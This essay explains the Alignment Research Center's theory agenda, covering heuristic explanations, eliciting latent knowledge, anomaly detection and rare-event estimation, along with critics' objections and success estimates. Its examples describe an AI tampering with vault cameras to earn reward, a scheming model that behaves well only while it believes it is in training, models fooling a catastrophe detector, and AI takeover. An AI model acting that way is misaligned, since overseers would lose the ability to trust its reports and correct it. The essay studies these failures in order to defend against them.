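# A bird's eye view of ARC's research: the case for aligning AI through formal explanations of neural networks

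## What ARC is trying to do and how its argument is built

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021, after four years leading alignment research at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation credits him with foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. ARC also once housed a team, ARC Evals, that tested the capabilities of AI models. That team became the independent organisation METR, according to METR's *Paul Christiano* profile page. The team's work was always separate from the theory discussed here.

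The Alignment Research Center's staff list has five full-time researchers in the theory group, including Christiano. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist who visited for two weeks compared the place to a university computer science lab. People there spent much of the day arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

In October 2024, Jacob Hilton, now vice president of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explained the reasons for ARC's mathematical research in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. ARC had released several pieces of research over the preceding months, some of which could stand alone, and Hilton wanted to show the plan that connected them. The plan relies on heuristic explanations, which are formal accounts of why a neural network behaves as it does. These explanations are weaker than proofs, and algorithms find and use them without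 any person having to read them. Hilton argues that they could help with two central problems in alignment.

### Intent alignment and the worst-case method

The top-level goal of Hilton's plan is intent alignment, which means designing AI systems that are trying to do what their operators want. A system can make honest mistakes and still be intent-aligned, but not if it deceives its operators, however competent it is.

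The Alignment Research Center (ARC) predicts on its website that modern machine learning would produce severe misalignment if developers scaled it up far enough. It says practitioners may adapt before anything catastrophic happens, but would run less risk if they already had methods that keep working as systems become more intelligent. ARC calls the search for such methods "scalable alignment".

ARC conducts the search using a "builder-breaker" method. One researcher, acting as builder, proposes a training algorithm. Another, acting as breaker, looks for any plausible story in which the algorithm eventually fails, and the builder then has to repair the proposal or drop it. Where success depends on an unknown fact about future systems, such as how they will generalise from their training, the breaker may assume the worst. ARC also runs experiments, mostly to generate and probe theoretical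 ideas.

ARC says this method is fast because researchers can rule out most algorithms on paper without implementing them. ARC also says they may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. That drawback seems fairly large, since an algorithm could fail in the breaker's story and still work on every network anyone ever trains. A rejection is therefore weak evidence about whether an algorithm would work in practice. Survival would be much stronger evidence, because the algorithm's success wouldn't depend on guessing correctly how advanced AI turns out.

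### A diamond in a vault, and a model that waits

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it believes rather than what it predicts a human would think. ARC's original report used the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI operates the vault's machinery, and its human overseers see the room only through cameras. They reward the AI when the cameras show the diamond in its place.

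The AI can earn that reward either by keeping the diamond safe or by interfering with the cameras so that they still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. ARC calls the second sensor tampering. An AI able to plan this would probably have information about whether the diamond is still there somewhere in its internal computation, and in this sense it "knows". The overseers want to access that information.

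The obvious proposal is to train the AI to answer questions about the vault, using cases where people are sure of the right answer. The breaker can easily reply that the AI might learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would say, instead of learning to answer truthfully. Both strategies give identical answers on every case that people can check, so training can't separate them. Their answers differ only when the cameras are wrong, which is when the overseers most need the truth.

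The other target problem is alignment robustness, which means that an AI system stays aligned with its operators' intent on inputs unlike those in its training data. Hilton's main example of a failure is deceptive alignment, also known as scheming. In this scenario, a model has some aim of its own and can reason about the objective its developers are training it on. It behaves well while it appears to be in training, because training rewards good behaviour, and stops behaving well when it detects clues that training is over.

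As with the vault, a sincere model and a scheming one can look the same on all the available evidence. If both earn the same training score, a developer who adjusts the model on its score alone can't push a scheming model towards sincerity. More tests of the same kind don't help much if the model can recognise a test. ARC tries to address both problems by looking at how the network produced its behaviour.

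### The diagram

Hilton presents the plan as a diagram with four levels of zoom, each showing more boxes than the last. The first level shows only intent alignment, approached through scalable methods. The second adds ELK and alignment robustness, the subproblems that most of ARC's research attempts to solve. The third adds heuristic explanations as the tool for both.

The fourth level describes how the tool would help. Low probability estimation (LPE) estimates how often a model produces a kind of output too rare to show up in testing. A developer could use it to select models for which no explanation can be found of why they would ever act catastrophically, even hypothetically. Mechanism distinction tells apart outputs that look alike but have different internal causes. For example, a model might report that a diamond is safe because the diamond is safe or because the video feed was doctored.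 ARC's favoured method for this in 2024 was mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which flags an output if its cause isn't covered by the explanation of the model's normal behaviour.

| Part of the plan | What solving it would provide | What it should help with |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | A formal account of a network's behaviour that algorithms can use | LPE and mechanism distinction |
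| LPE | An estimate of how often a model would do something rare and catastrophic | Alignment robustness |
| Mechanism distinction | A way to notice that a familiar-looking output has an unusual cause | ELK and alignment robustness |
| ELK | Honest reports of what a model believes | Alignment robustness, and a better training signal |
| Alignment robustness | Good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | Intent alignment |

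An arrow between two boxes means only that solving one problem should help solve the other. Hilton adds in a footnote that a problem may require solving all of its subproblems or just any one of them.

Whether a goal requires solving all of its subproblems or any one of them makes a big difference to how likely the plan is to work. If two subproblems each have an independent 50% chance of being solved, a goal that requires both has a 25% chance, while a goal that can be reached through either one has a 75% chance. A diagram with many arrows can therefore show a plan with several fallbacks or many ways to fail.

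In the upper part of ARC's diagram, LPE and mechanism distinction are alternative routes to alignment robustness. Within mechanism distinction, safe distillation can replace MAD if developers have a formal specification of what they want the model to report.

Other parts look more like joint requirements. Robustness preserves whatever alignment a model acquired in training, so it is little use if the training rewarded the wrong thing. If overseers reward the vault AI for good camera footage, a robust AI could reliably pursue good footage even when that isn't what they want. Hilton therefore also uses ELK for outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that rewards what people want. Honest reports would let the reward depend on information the model has but its overseers lack.

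Every route also starts from heuristic explanations. If those turn out to be impossible, or take too much computation to find, LPE and mechanism distinction in ARC's sense both fail, and the fallbacks higher up in the plan can't help. To produce these explanations, ARC needs both a formal notion of an explanation and an efficient way to search for explanations that fit it.

ARC has since changed parts of the plan. On June 9, 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer published *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, speaking for himself and not for the whole organisation. He wrote that Hilton's post leaves out a lot of what ARC now considers central. In Winer's version, ARC would monitor a model's training, record structure as it forms in the network, use that record to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. The estimation branch of Hilton's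 diagram is now the main approach, while MAD is optional and mostly "on the back burner".

That raises a difficulty for the vault problem, since MAD was the most promising route to ELK in the 2024 diagram. Winer does list "something to align to" among the required ingredients, meaning a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, by how good they are. He also calls it the most neglected part of the agenda. His post was the newest entry on ARC's blog as of November 2026.

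### How likely its supporters and critics think it is to work

Christiano left ARC's leadership to work on AI safety for the US government and returned as executive director in August 2026. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) presents ARC's approach as the most promising single backup plan in case the usual methods fail. He estimates a 20-30% chance that, before AI is "broadly superhuman", existing alignment and control methods will break down, so that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

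He wants a backup because the existing methods could fail together. All methods that adjust training in the hope of better generalisation could fail if very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up. Monitoring and control stop working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when an untrusted AI adviser points it out. Better detection of misalignment would still be valuable, but a developer who detects it may have no good response.

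Christiano himself raises an argument against ARC, based on the other 70-80%. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle be enough but that an AI takeover happens anyway because developers implement them badly. Anyone who agrees might reasonably decide to work on implementation instead.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. To reach them, ARC must do three things: find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the methods to models trained on real-world data, and get estimates from the explanations that are good enough to answer questions that random testing can't. These goals depend on two assumptions. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding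 the explanations for neural networks is tractable.

Christiano then estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Leaving aside the smaller benefits he also counts, a 10% chance of success gives this figure if success removes about a fifth of the risk, after allowing for the chance that someone would have succeeded without ARC's current work. The case for ARC therefore depends on a large but unlikely payoff, and Christiano himself calls it a gamble.

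David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, is far less hopeful. After leaving, he wrote a sequence of critical posts, which Hilton (2025) recommended to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* on May 3, 2025. Matolcsi reports that ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious plan a 10-20% chance of success, while he puts it at about 0%. He is somewhat nervous about sounding overconfident, but says the stakes are so high that he would have gone back to the job if his estimate were any higher. He does see a decent chance that the research will produce some useful empirical technique along the way.

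None of these numbers comes from a model or a track record, and they don't all measure the same thing. Matolcsi judged the plan as he knew it before the changes Winer describes. Still, Christiano's 10% in 2026 is at the bottom of the range Matolcsi attributes to the staff, so the technical progress in between doesn't seem to have made ARC's leader more confident than his colleagues were then.

Other groups have meanwhile moved away from comparably ambitious goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues said their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to more immediate problems. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported a similar shift at Anthropic away from a long-term agenda of fully understanding how models work. These decisions are only indirect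 evidence about ARC, because both teams sought explanations that people could understand and ARC has dropped that requirement. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human.

Christiano wrote in August 2026 that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6-12 months, because it is now pursuing a specific and falsifiable technical bet. But the time available may also be short. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on November 16, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Christiano also said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This is compatible with his 20-30% estimate,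 which is for the failure of all existing methods together and concerns a less extreme level of capability.

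## Heuristic explanations: what they are and whether they can be found

A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so a claim like "this network answers correctly on 95% of inputs" is a mathematical statement, provided the inputs are precisely specified. A mathematician could try to prove it, while an interpretability researcher could study the network's parts and describe in words what each does. Like proofs, ARC's heuristic explanations are formal, but they may rest on the kind of reasonable guess that interpretability researchers routinely make.

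### What is wrong with proofs

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* starts from an experiment by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, which ARC supported. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) to find the largest number in a list, then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the tightest bound, while the shortest uses only the fact that accuracy can't be below 0%. In between, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave tighter bounds for their length, but the best bound still got looser as the proofs got shorter.

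This happens because a proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour being explained. For any interaction the proof doesn't calculate, it must assume the worst case. ARC thinks these worst-case assumptions would make proofs unworkable for large networks.

Proving that something lacks structure is hard in general. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect otherwise. A heuristic explanation is based on the default assumption that structure is absent, with the estimate adjusted for any structure someone has pointed out. Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. If a neuron in an image network detects curves and feeds into a later curve detector, they count the earlier neuron as part of the explanation for the later one, without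 proving that no other neuron cancels its effect.

ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the transformer in the experiment. Because it approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, its estimates carry no guarantee, but they came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which Christiano co-wrote, turns this default into the principle that quantities should be treated as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Its example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If whether n is prime has no bearing on whether n + 2 is prime, both are prime with probability 1/(ln N)², and there should be roughly N/(ln N)² pairs below N. This quantity grows without limit, so on this assumption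 there should be infinitely many twin primes.

The natural logarithm of numbers near 10,000 is about 9.2, which gives each number a 1 in 85 chance of starting a pair. The hundred numbers from 10,000 to 10,100 should contain about 1.2 pairs. They contain four, but such a short interval is a poor test.

A longer range shows how new arguments change an estimate. Adding up the chances for every number below a million gives about 6,200 pairs. But if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 12,500. Since n isn't a multiple of 3, n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third, which lowers the estimate to about 9,400. Similar corrections for all the larger primes bring it to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

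All of these corrections are valid, but the first moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone could push the estimate up or down by choosing which corrections to include. Hilton lists this as an open subproblem called cherry-picking. An algorithm must find explanations in a way that doesn't systematically bias the resulting estimates.

Heuristic arguments of this kind have a good record in number theory. In a post on the Alignment Research Center's blog, Winer describes a running total that adds 1 for each number with an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 for each number with an odd number. If the values are unrelated, the total should behave like a series of coin flips and grow hardly faster than the square root of the range. That growth rate is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved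 the hypothesis with internal Claude models on November 20, 2026. The heuristic argument had given the same answer long before then.

The twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, is still open. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* gives a proof by GPT-6 Astra that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are at most 186 apart. Sharifi (2026) used the same model to lower the bound to 182 in *Prime gaps at most 182*.

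Mathematicians have no formal rules for heuristic arguments. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), found few earlier attempts to write any down. Matolcsi says that a formal language for all heuristic arguments would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics. By the time he left, ARC had put that project aside to focus on the parts it needed for neural networks.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

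An algorithm that searches for good explanations needs a score to improve. ARC's proposal is surprise accounting, which uses one formula:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation

Both terms are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin flip. The first term counts the things in the explanation that work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the phenomenon remains given the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

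ARC works through an example of a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs, made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. Its two halves receive the same inputs and meet at a final OR gate.

| What the explanation points out | Bits spent on it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
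| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, we treat each of the 256 outputs as a coin flip that came up TRUE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

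The NOT gates follow a pattern across 15 pairs of matching wires. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both do or neither does. This makes the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation that starts at −1 and halves at each layer until it reaches −0.125 at the final gate. This correlation raises the estimated chance of TRUE slightly, from 0.75 to 0.78125. The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. The bottom half's output is therefore always the opposite of the top half's, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

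There is probably no better explanation. ARC chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its negation and joined them with an OR gate, so the 23 bits account for everything ARC did to make the circuit special. The same reasoning works for a network that has memorised a list of facts, where a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

The third row of the table looks like a problem for automatic search, though. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves barely more than that, but the full explanation depends on it. A search that kept only clear improvements could stop at 107 bits and never reach 23. ARC hopes to use gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train networks, and this works best when partial explanations already reduce the total number of bits.

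The bit counts also depend on a choice of background assumption. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely to begin with. ARC has acknowledged that this choice is somewhat arbitrary and that ARC had no general solution.

### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to interpretability from mathematics, likes ARC's work on independence but objects to its place at the root of Hilton's diagram. He compares this to Stephen Wolfram's belief that ideas based on cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules) will describe all of physics. Wolfram could draw a diagram with automata at the root and all of science above them, but that wouldn't be evidence that automata are the right foundation.

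Vaintrob thinks surprise accounting has the same gap. It gives a useful score to an interpretation somebody already has, but doesn't show that better independence assumptions would lead anyone to an interpretation. He wanted more experiments on which assumptions fit real networks. For example, he asked which would be right for the random texture of a cat's fur in an image generator, and said ARC had no guess.

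Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and said that his reply didn't fully rebut it. He separated four versions of ARC's claim, from least to most specific:

1. Explanations should be mathematical, not "story-centric". He felt comfortable defending this.
2. They should also fit information-theoretic intuitions such as surprise accounting. He thought this quite promising.
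3. They should be loosely based on independence assumptions. This was a reasonable best guess, but ARC shouldn't be too attached to it.
4. They should satisfy particular formal properties that ARC had proposed for estimators. This was probably too specific, and ARC had spent too much effort on it.

His case against stories in words is partly practical. Interpretability had rarely beaten simpler methods at useful tasks, and AI systems may have concepts that people have no words for. Stories are also hard to analyse under worst-case assumptions. Nor did he accept that a complicated system can only be understood piece by piece. Gradient descent is a simple mathematical procedure that produces very complicated networks, so a similar procedure might produce explanations of them.

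Vaintrob replied that a young science shouldn't be judged by its usefulness, just as Darwin's ideas deserved credit before they improved crop breeding. He agreed that the final theory would be mathematical and too complicated to tell as a simple story. But he expected it to come from studying particular systems closely, as theories in physics did, rather than from a framework chosen in advance.

In his reply, Hilton abandons much of the position that Vaintrob criticized. The claim he defends with confidence doesn't involve independence, and it is too broad to guide what a researcher should build. ARC's later success at estimating the behaviour of random networks supports the independence approach better than anything ARC had in 2024. But random networks are untrained, and Vaintrob asked about the structure that learning creates.

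### Does everything have an explanation?

The first of Christiano's two bets is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. According to ARC, the term comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked in a paper why mathematicians sometimes believe unproved statements. Christiano's evidence is that, in the history of science, when something such as a simulation of billiard balls or a search algorithm gave a surprising result, researchers essentially always found an analysis that roughly agreed with it.

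Hilton explains that the principle applies only when coincidences occur much more often than chance would predict, or when someone has had to select for them. ARC's computational version uses reversible circuits, which scramble a string of 3n bits without losing information. In some circuits, no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. If such a circuit scrambled its inputs randomly, each of the 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. One would expect about 2ⁿ such outputs, so getting none is too unlikely to happen by chance in any circuit of reasonable size.

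ARC conjectures that there is an efficient checking algorithm that takes a circuit and a piece of advice. The algorithm would accept every circuit with the property when given some reasonably short advice suited to that circuit, and would reject at least 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The advice serves as the explanation. It only has to distinguish the circuit from nearly all random ones, not prove that the circuit has the property.

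Matolcsi finds the principle at least somewhat plausible for mathematics, but knows of a difficult case, the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which every two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The number of rows must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4, and the conjecture is that such a matrix exists for every multiple of 4. Most mathematicians believe this, but ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it.

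A naive estimate that treats the conditions as independent even suggests that large Hadamard matrices should not exist. An n × n grid has n² free signs, but about n²/2 pairs of rows must each be orthogonal, and a random pair is less likely to be orthogonal as n grows. The estimated number of Hadamard matrices therefore falls towards zero for large n. Any explanation of why they exist must use structure that this estimate leaves out.

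The conjecture is still open, but the evidence for it has grown. For years, 668 was the smallest order for which nobody knew a Hadamard matrix. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Alpöge and two others, working with Claude, announced matrices for that order and every other missing order up to 2000. They published the matrices without explaining how they found them, and ARC still has no explanation of why the conjecture would be true. If it is true and no explanation exists, the universal principle is false. Trained networks might still all have explanations, but ARC's worst-case method was meant to avoid relying on such luck.

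### Finding explanations while the model trains

Christiano's second and riskier bet is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated ones, and he hopes it can also find explanations for them.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an early argument that such explanations can be found. Suppose an explanation needs no more parameters than the model it explains (175 billion for GPT-3). An exhaustive search would then find the explanation at least as fast as it would find the model. If training instead changes the model in many small steps, each step should require only a similarly small change to the explanation.

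The argument fails as it stands, because explanations can be larger than the systems they explain. The rules of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, fit in perhaps 200 bits, but a regularity in it might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC responds that small moving patterns called gliders matter only because they often appear by chance, so a search using as much compute as the simulation would find them. ARC's revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the model. ARC had no clear counterexample, but it also had no strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case.

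Cryptography gives ARC a further reason to record a model's structure from the start of training, before later changes can disguise it. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond its inputs and outputs. Winer argues on the Alignment Research Center's blog that if a model's workings could be hidden in its weights in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

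Winer suspects that a short description of how a network came about may also be a good description of its structure. For example, AlphaZero learned board games without training data, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed fully determines the network. Running that program means repeating the training, so ARC might also need longer programs that run faster.

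Following a model through training raises practical problems. Matolcsi considers a developer that has stopped training models from scratch and only adjusts an old base model. ARC would have missed the base model's original training, which it needed to follow, and might have to ask the company to start again. A language model also spends much of its training learning to predict text, long before anyone trains it to guard a vault. The explanation of its predictions would have to be general enough to turn into an explanation of any later behaviour, which Matolcsi finds very daunting.

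### Facts the model learned from the world

Matolcsi worries most about patterns that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text did. The full explanation involves American political history, which isn't in the weights. ARC calls such a pattern an empirical regularity, and a sensible method should accept it without further explanation. But a method that accepts too much could also accept, without explanation, that "the model behaves nicely in tests whenever we ask it to", which would be true of a scheming model too.

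In 2025 ARC planned to limit the search to some percentage of the model's training compute and use a scoring rule to direct it towards the most important questions, rather than draw a sharp line. Deciding how to divide this limited budget is the problem of capacity allocation. Matolcsi's example is a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better. But an algorithm rewarded for finding such explanations could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never knew, before it reached any deception in the model.

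Other behaviour depends on things outside the network. If a model solves problems with a Python interpreter or a search engine, explaining its success requires explaining why those tools work. ARC's answer was that the explanation should "know as much as the model knows", but Matolcsi never understood how to make this precise.

People also explain many events by the goals of others, which Matolcsi calls teleological explanation. For example, someone expects food in a shop because competent employees have the job of stocking the shelves. Some of these explanations are unavoidable because the world is full of agents, but "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

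In reply, Hilton first suggested that the best case for the agenda was a more limited goal, a formal framework that ARC could convincingly apply to neural networks. After more discussion, he agreed that no realistic alignment application could avoid empirical regularities, because any realistic model learns from real data. He thought this problem was worth some effort in parallel, though he still expected it to be easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

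In his reply, after his return in 2026, Christiano says ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. ARC used to think that some facts that don't depend on outside data, such as a chess queen being worth about nine pawns, might count as brute regularities. Now it wants to calculate from a chess model's workings how much less likely the model is to win after losing its queen, more accurately than it could by playing many games.

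For models trained on real data, ARC would first learn facts about the data, preferring simple ones, and then derive the model's behaviour from them. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model. The claim "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the preference for simple facts would rule it out as a starting point.

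Christiano also thinks explaining the model no longer requires capacity allocation. ARC would build one explanation of the whole model and use it to answer typical questions. For a trillion-parameter network, the explanation would have roughly a trillion parameters. A very specific question might need some extra advice, about as long as the question. The explanation would leave out details with no structure, and the estimator would handle them by computing for longer.

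This is a good answer to the worry that ARC could call any awkward behaviour a regularity, because ARC couldn't do that if it failed to explain a network in a fully specified environment. The answer also gives a principled reason for treating "Barack" differently from good behaviour.

The apples and the Moon are a harder case. Christiano accepts that ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn, and proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss, which should cover at least what the model learned. But a preference for simple facts might favour gravity over two separate observations, which is the detour Matolcsi feared. Christiano treats tools similarly, with "the calculator gives accurate results" as another learned fact about the environment. He feels fairly good about this part, but ARC has given it less attention and doesn't plan to test it until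 it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

He mostly accepts the point about other agents. If an AI builds another AI, it will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned, and ARC offers no guarantee that it will solve that problem. He also admits that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

Those earlier steps can be tested on very small networks. In the second half of 2024, ARC made it a main goal to explain networks trained on algorithmic tasks, in particular "second argmax", the task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers wanted to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights and then check the estimate by sampling. The task, the network and the distribution of inputs are all formally defined, so the estimate doesn't depend on facts about the outside world.

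Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed by one method that explained several networks doing different tasks, and would then have some hope for realistic models. Success on second argmax alone would impress him less, since the method might work only on that task. In June 2026 Winer wrote on the Alignment Research Center's blog that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. He wrote that good examples on simple models would be a huge win, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

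## Estimating the probability of rare catastrophes

Suppose a developer can test a model on only 10,000 inputs, and the model behaves well on all of them. It might still misbehave on one input in 100,000 or one in a trillion, and it would be almost equally likely to pass the test in either case. Low probability estimation (LPE) aims to estimate such probabilities without first observing the bad behaviour.

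Rare behaviour matters because people may run a model on far more inputs after release than its developer could test, and because behaviour that is rare in testing can become common later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Few test inputs would look as if they came from 2032, but nearly all inputs would once that year arrives.

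Developers can also use adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that trigger bad behaviour and training the model on them. But a search can fail even when the probability of the behaviour is easy to work out. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives one chosen output would take an infeasible amount of computation, but if we treat the outputs as random, the probability of that output is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. ARC wants to estimate the probability of catastrophes in a similar way, from the structure of the model and without finding an example.

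### Training against an estimate

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center described a simple alignment scheme with three parts. A model M turns an input x into an output M(x). A catastrophe detector C labels that output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. D is a probability distribution over inputs. The probability of catastrophe is then the average label:

Probability of catastrophe = E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D

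One optimisation process changes D to make this number as high as possible, while another changes M to make it as low as possible. The detector could be a group of language models that investigate each output at length. This might make it much slower than M, and too slow for developers to run on every output after release. M might also learn to fool the detector, which ARC hopes to prevent with MAD.

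The scheme needs an efficient way to calculate the average. Suppose C outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one output in a million. If we can tell from the structure of M and D that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. Sampling for each condition separately would take about 3 million runs in total to see each one about once, and a reliable estimate might take 300 million.

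The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate.

### An early test on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be a model's most likely next token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated inputs from eight distributions, including random hexadecimal characters and fragments of Spanish, and drew each token independently.

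For each model and distribution, the experiments used 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured over 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs of the model. Each estimation method was then limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, too few for random sampling to usually produce a given target even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They used the model's gradients to find input tokens that made the target more likely, sampled those tokens more often, and reweighted the results to correct for the oversampling. One treated each input position separately, while the other changed one token at a time and could account for interactions between tokens.

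Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, is based on ARC's presumption of independence. It records the model's activations just before the final step and splits each one into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real samples give about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic samples that would produce the target token.

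Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the formula p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. The formula penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat random sampling.

The method closest to ARC's agenda performed worse. ARC stayed interested in that method because training against an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, which developers can already do. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later reported weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate rare events, because two parts of the decomposition can be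 uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

The task was also much easier than predicting a real catastrophe, which would probably involve a long series of words or actions instead of a single token.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC reorganised its work around a more specific goal, the MSP. This is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation can do at least as well as random sampling for the same computation. In ARC's statement, every network architecture has an estimator G, and every setting θ of the network's parameters has an explanation π, at most about as long as θ. G receives θ, π, a question c about the network and a tolerance ε, and must meet three conditions:

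- **Run time:** at most a constant times (1/ε²) × the time needed to run the network once.
- **Error:** the average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))² is at most ε² × the average over c of Var(c). Here μ(c) and Var(c) are the mean and variance of the network's output for question c over random inputs.
- **Method:** G must be mechanistic.

The limits on run time and error match those of averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, G can run for about as long as 10,000 runs of the network would take, and must be about as accurate as the average of those runs.

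ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a crude heuristic argument gives 0 as an estimate of its average output. G then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, because it has found 100 ones among 2ⁿ inputs and has no structural argument that the other inputs behave the same way. For n = 20, the estimate is about 0.0001. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation, and G can return 1 once it has that explanation.

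Winer's rule of thumb, given on the Alignment Research Center's blog, is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the whole model, to individual neurons, and to anything built out of the model. An estimator may still choose at random which parts to examine. The rule would be far too cautious for most purposes, but it suits a scheming model, whose behaviour in tests is deliberately unrepresentative.

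ARC added the question c because, in its first version of the principle, π could just state the network's average output and G could copy it. In the revised version, c is chosen at random after π is fixed, and π is too short to list the answers to every possible question. G only has to do well on average over questions, because a specially chosen c could contain a complicated program that π doesn't explain.

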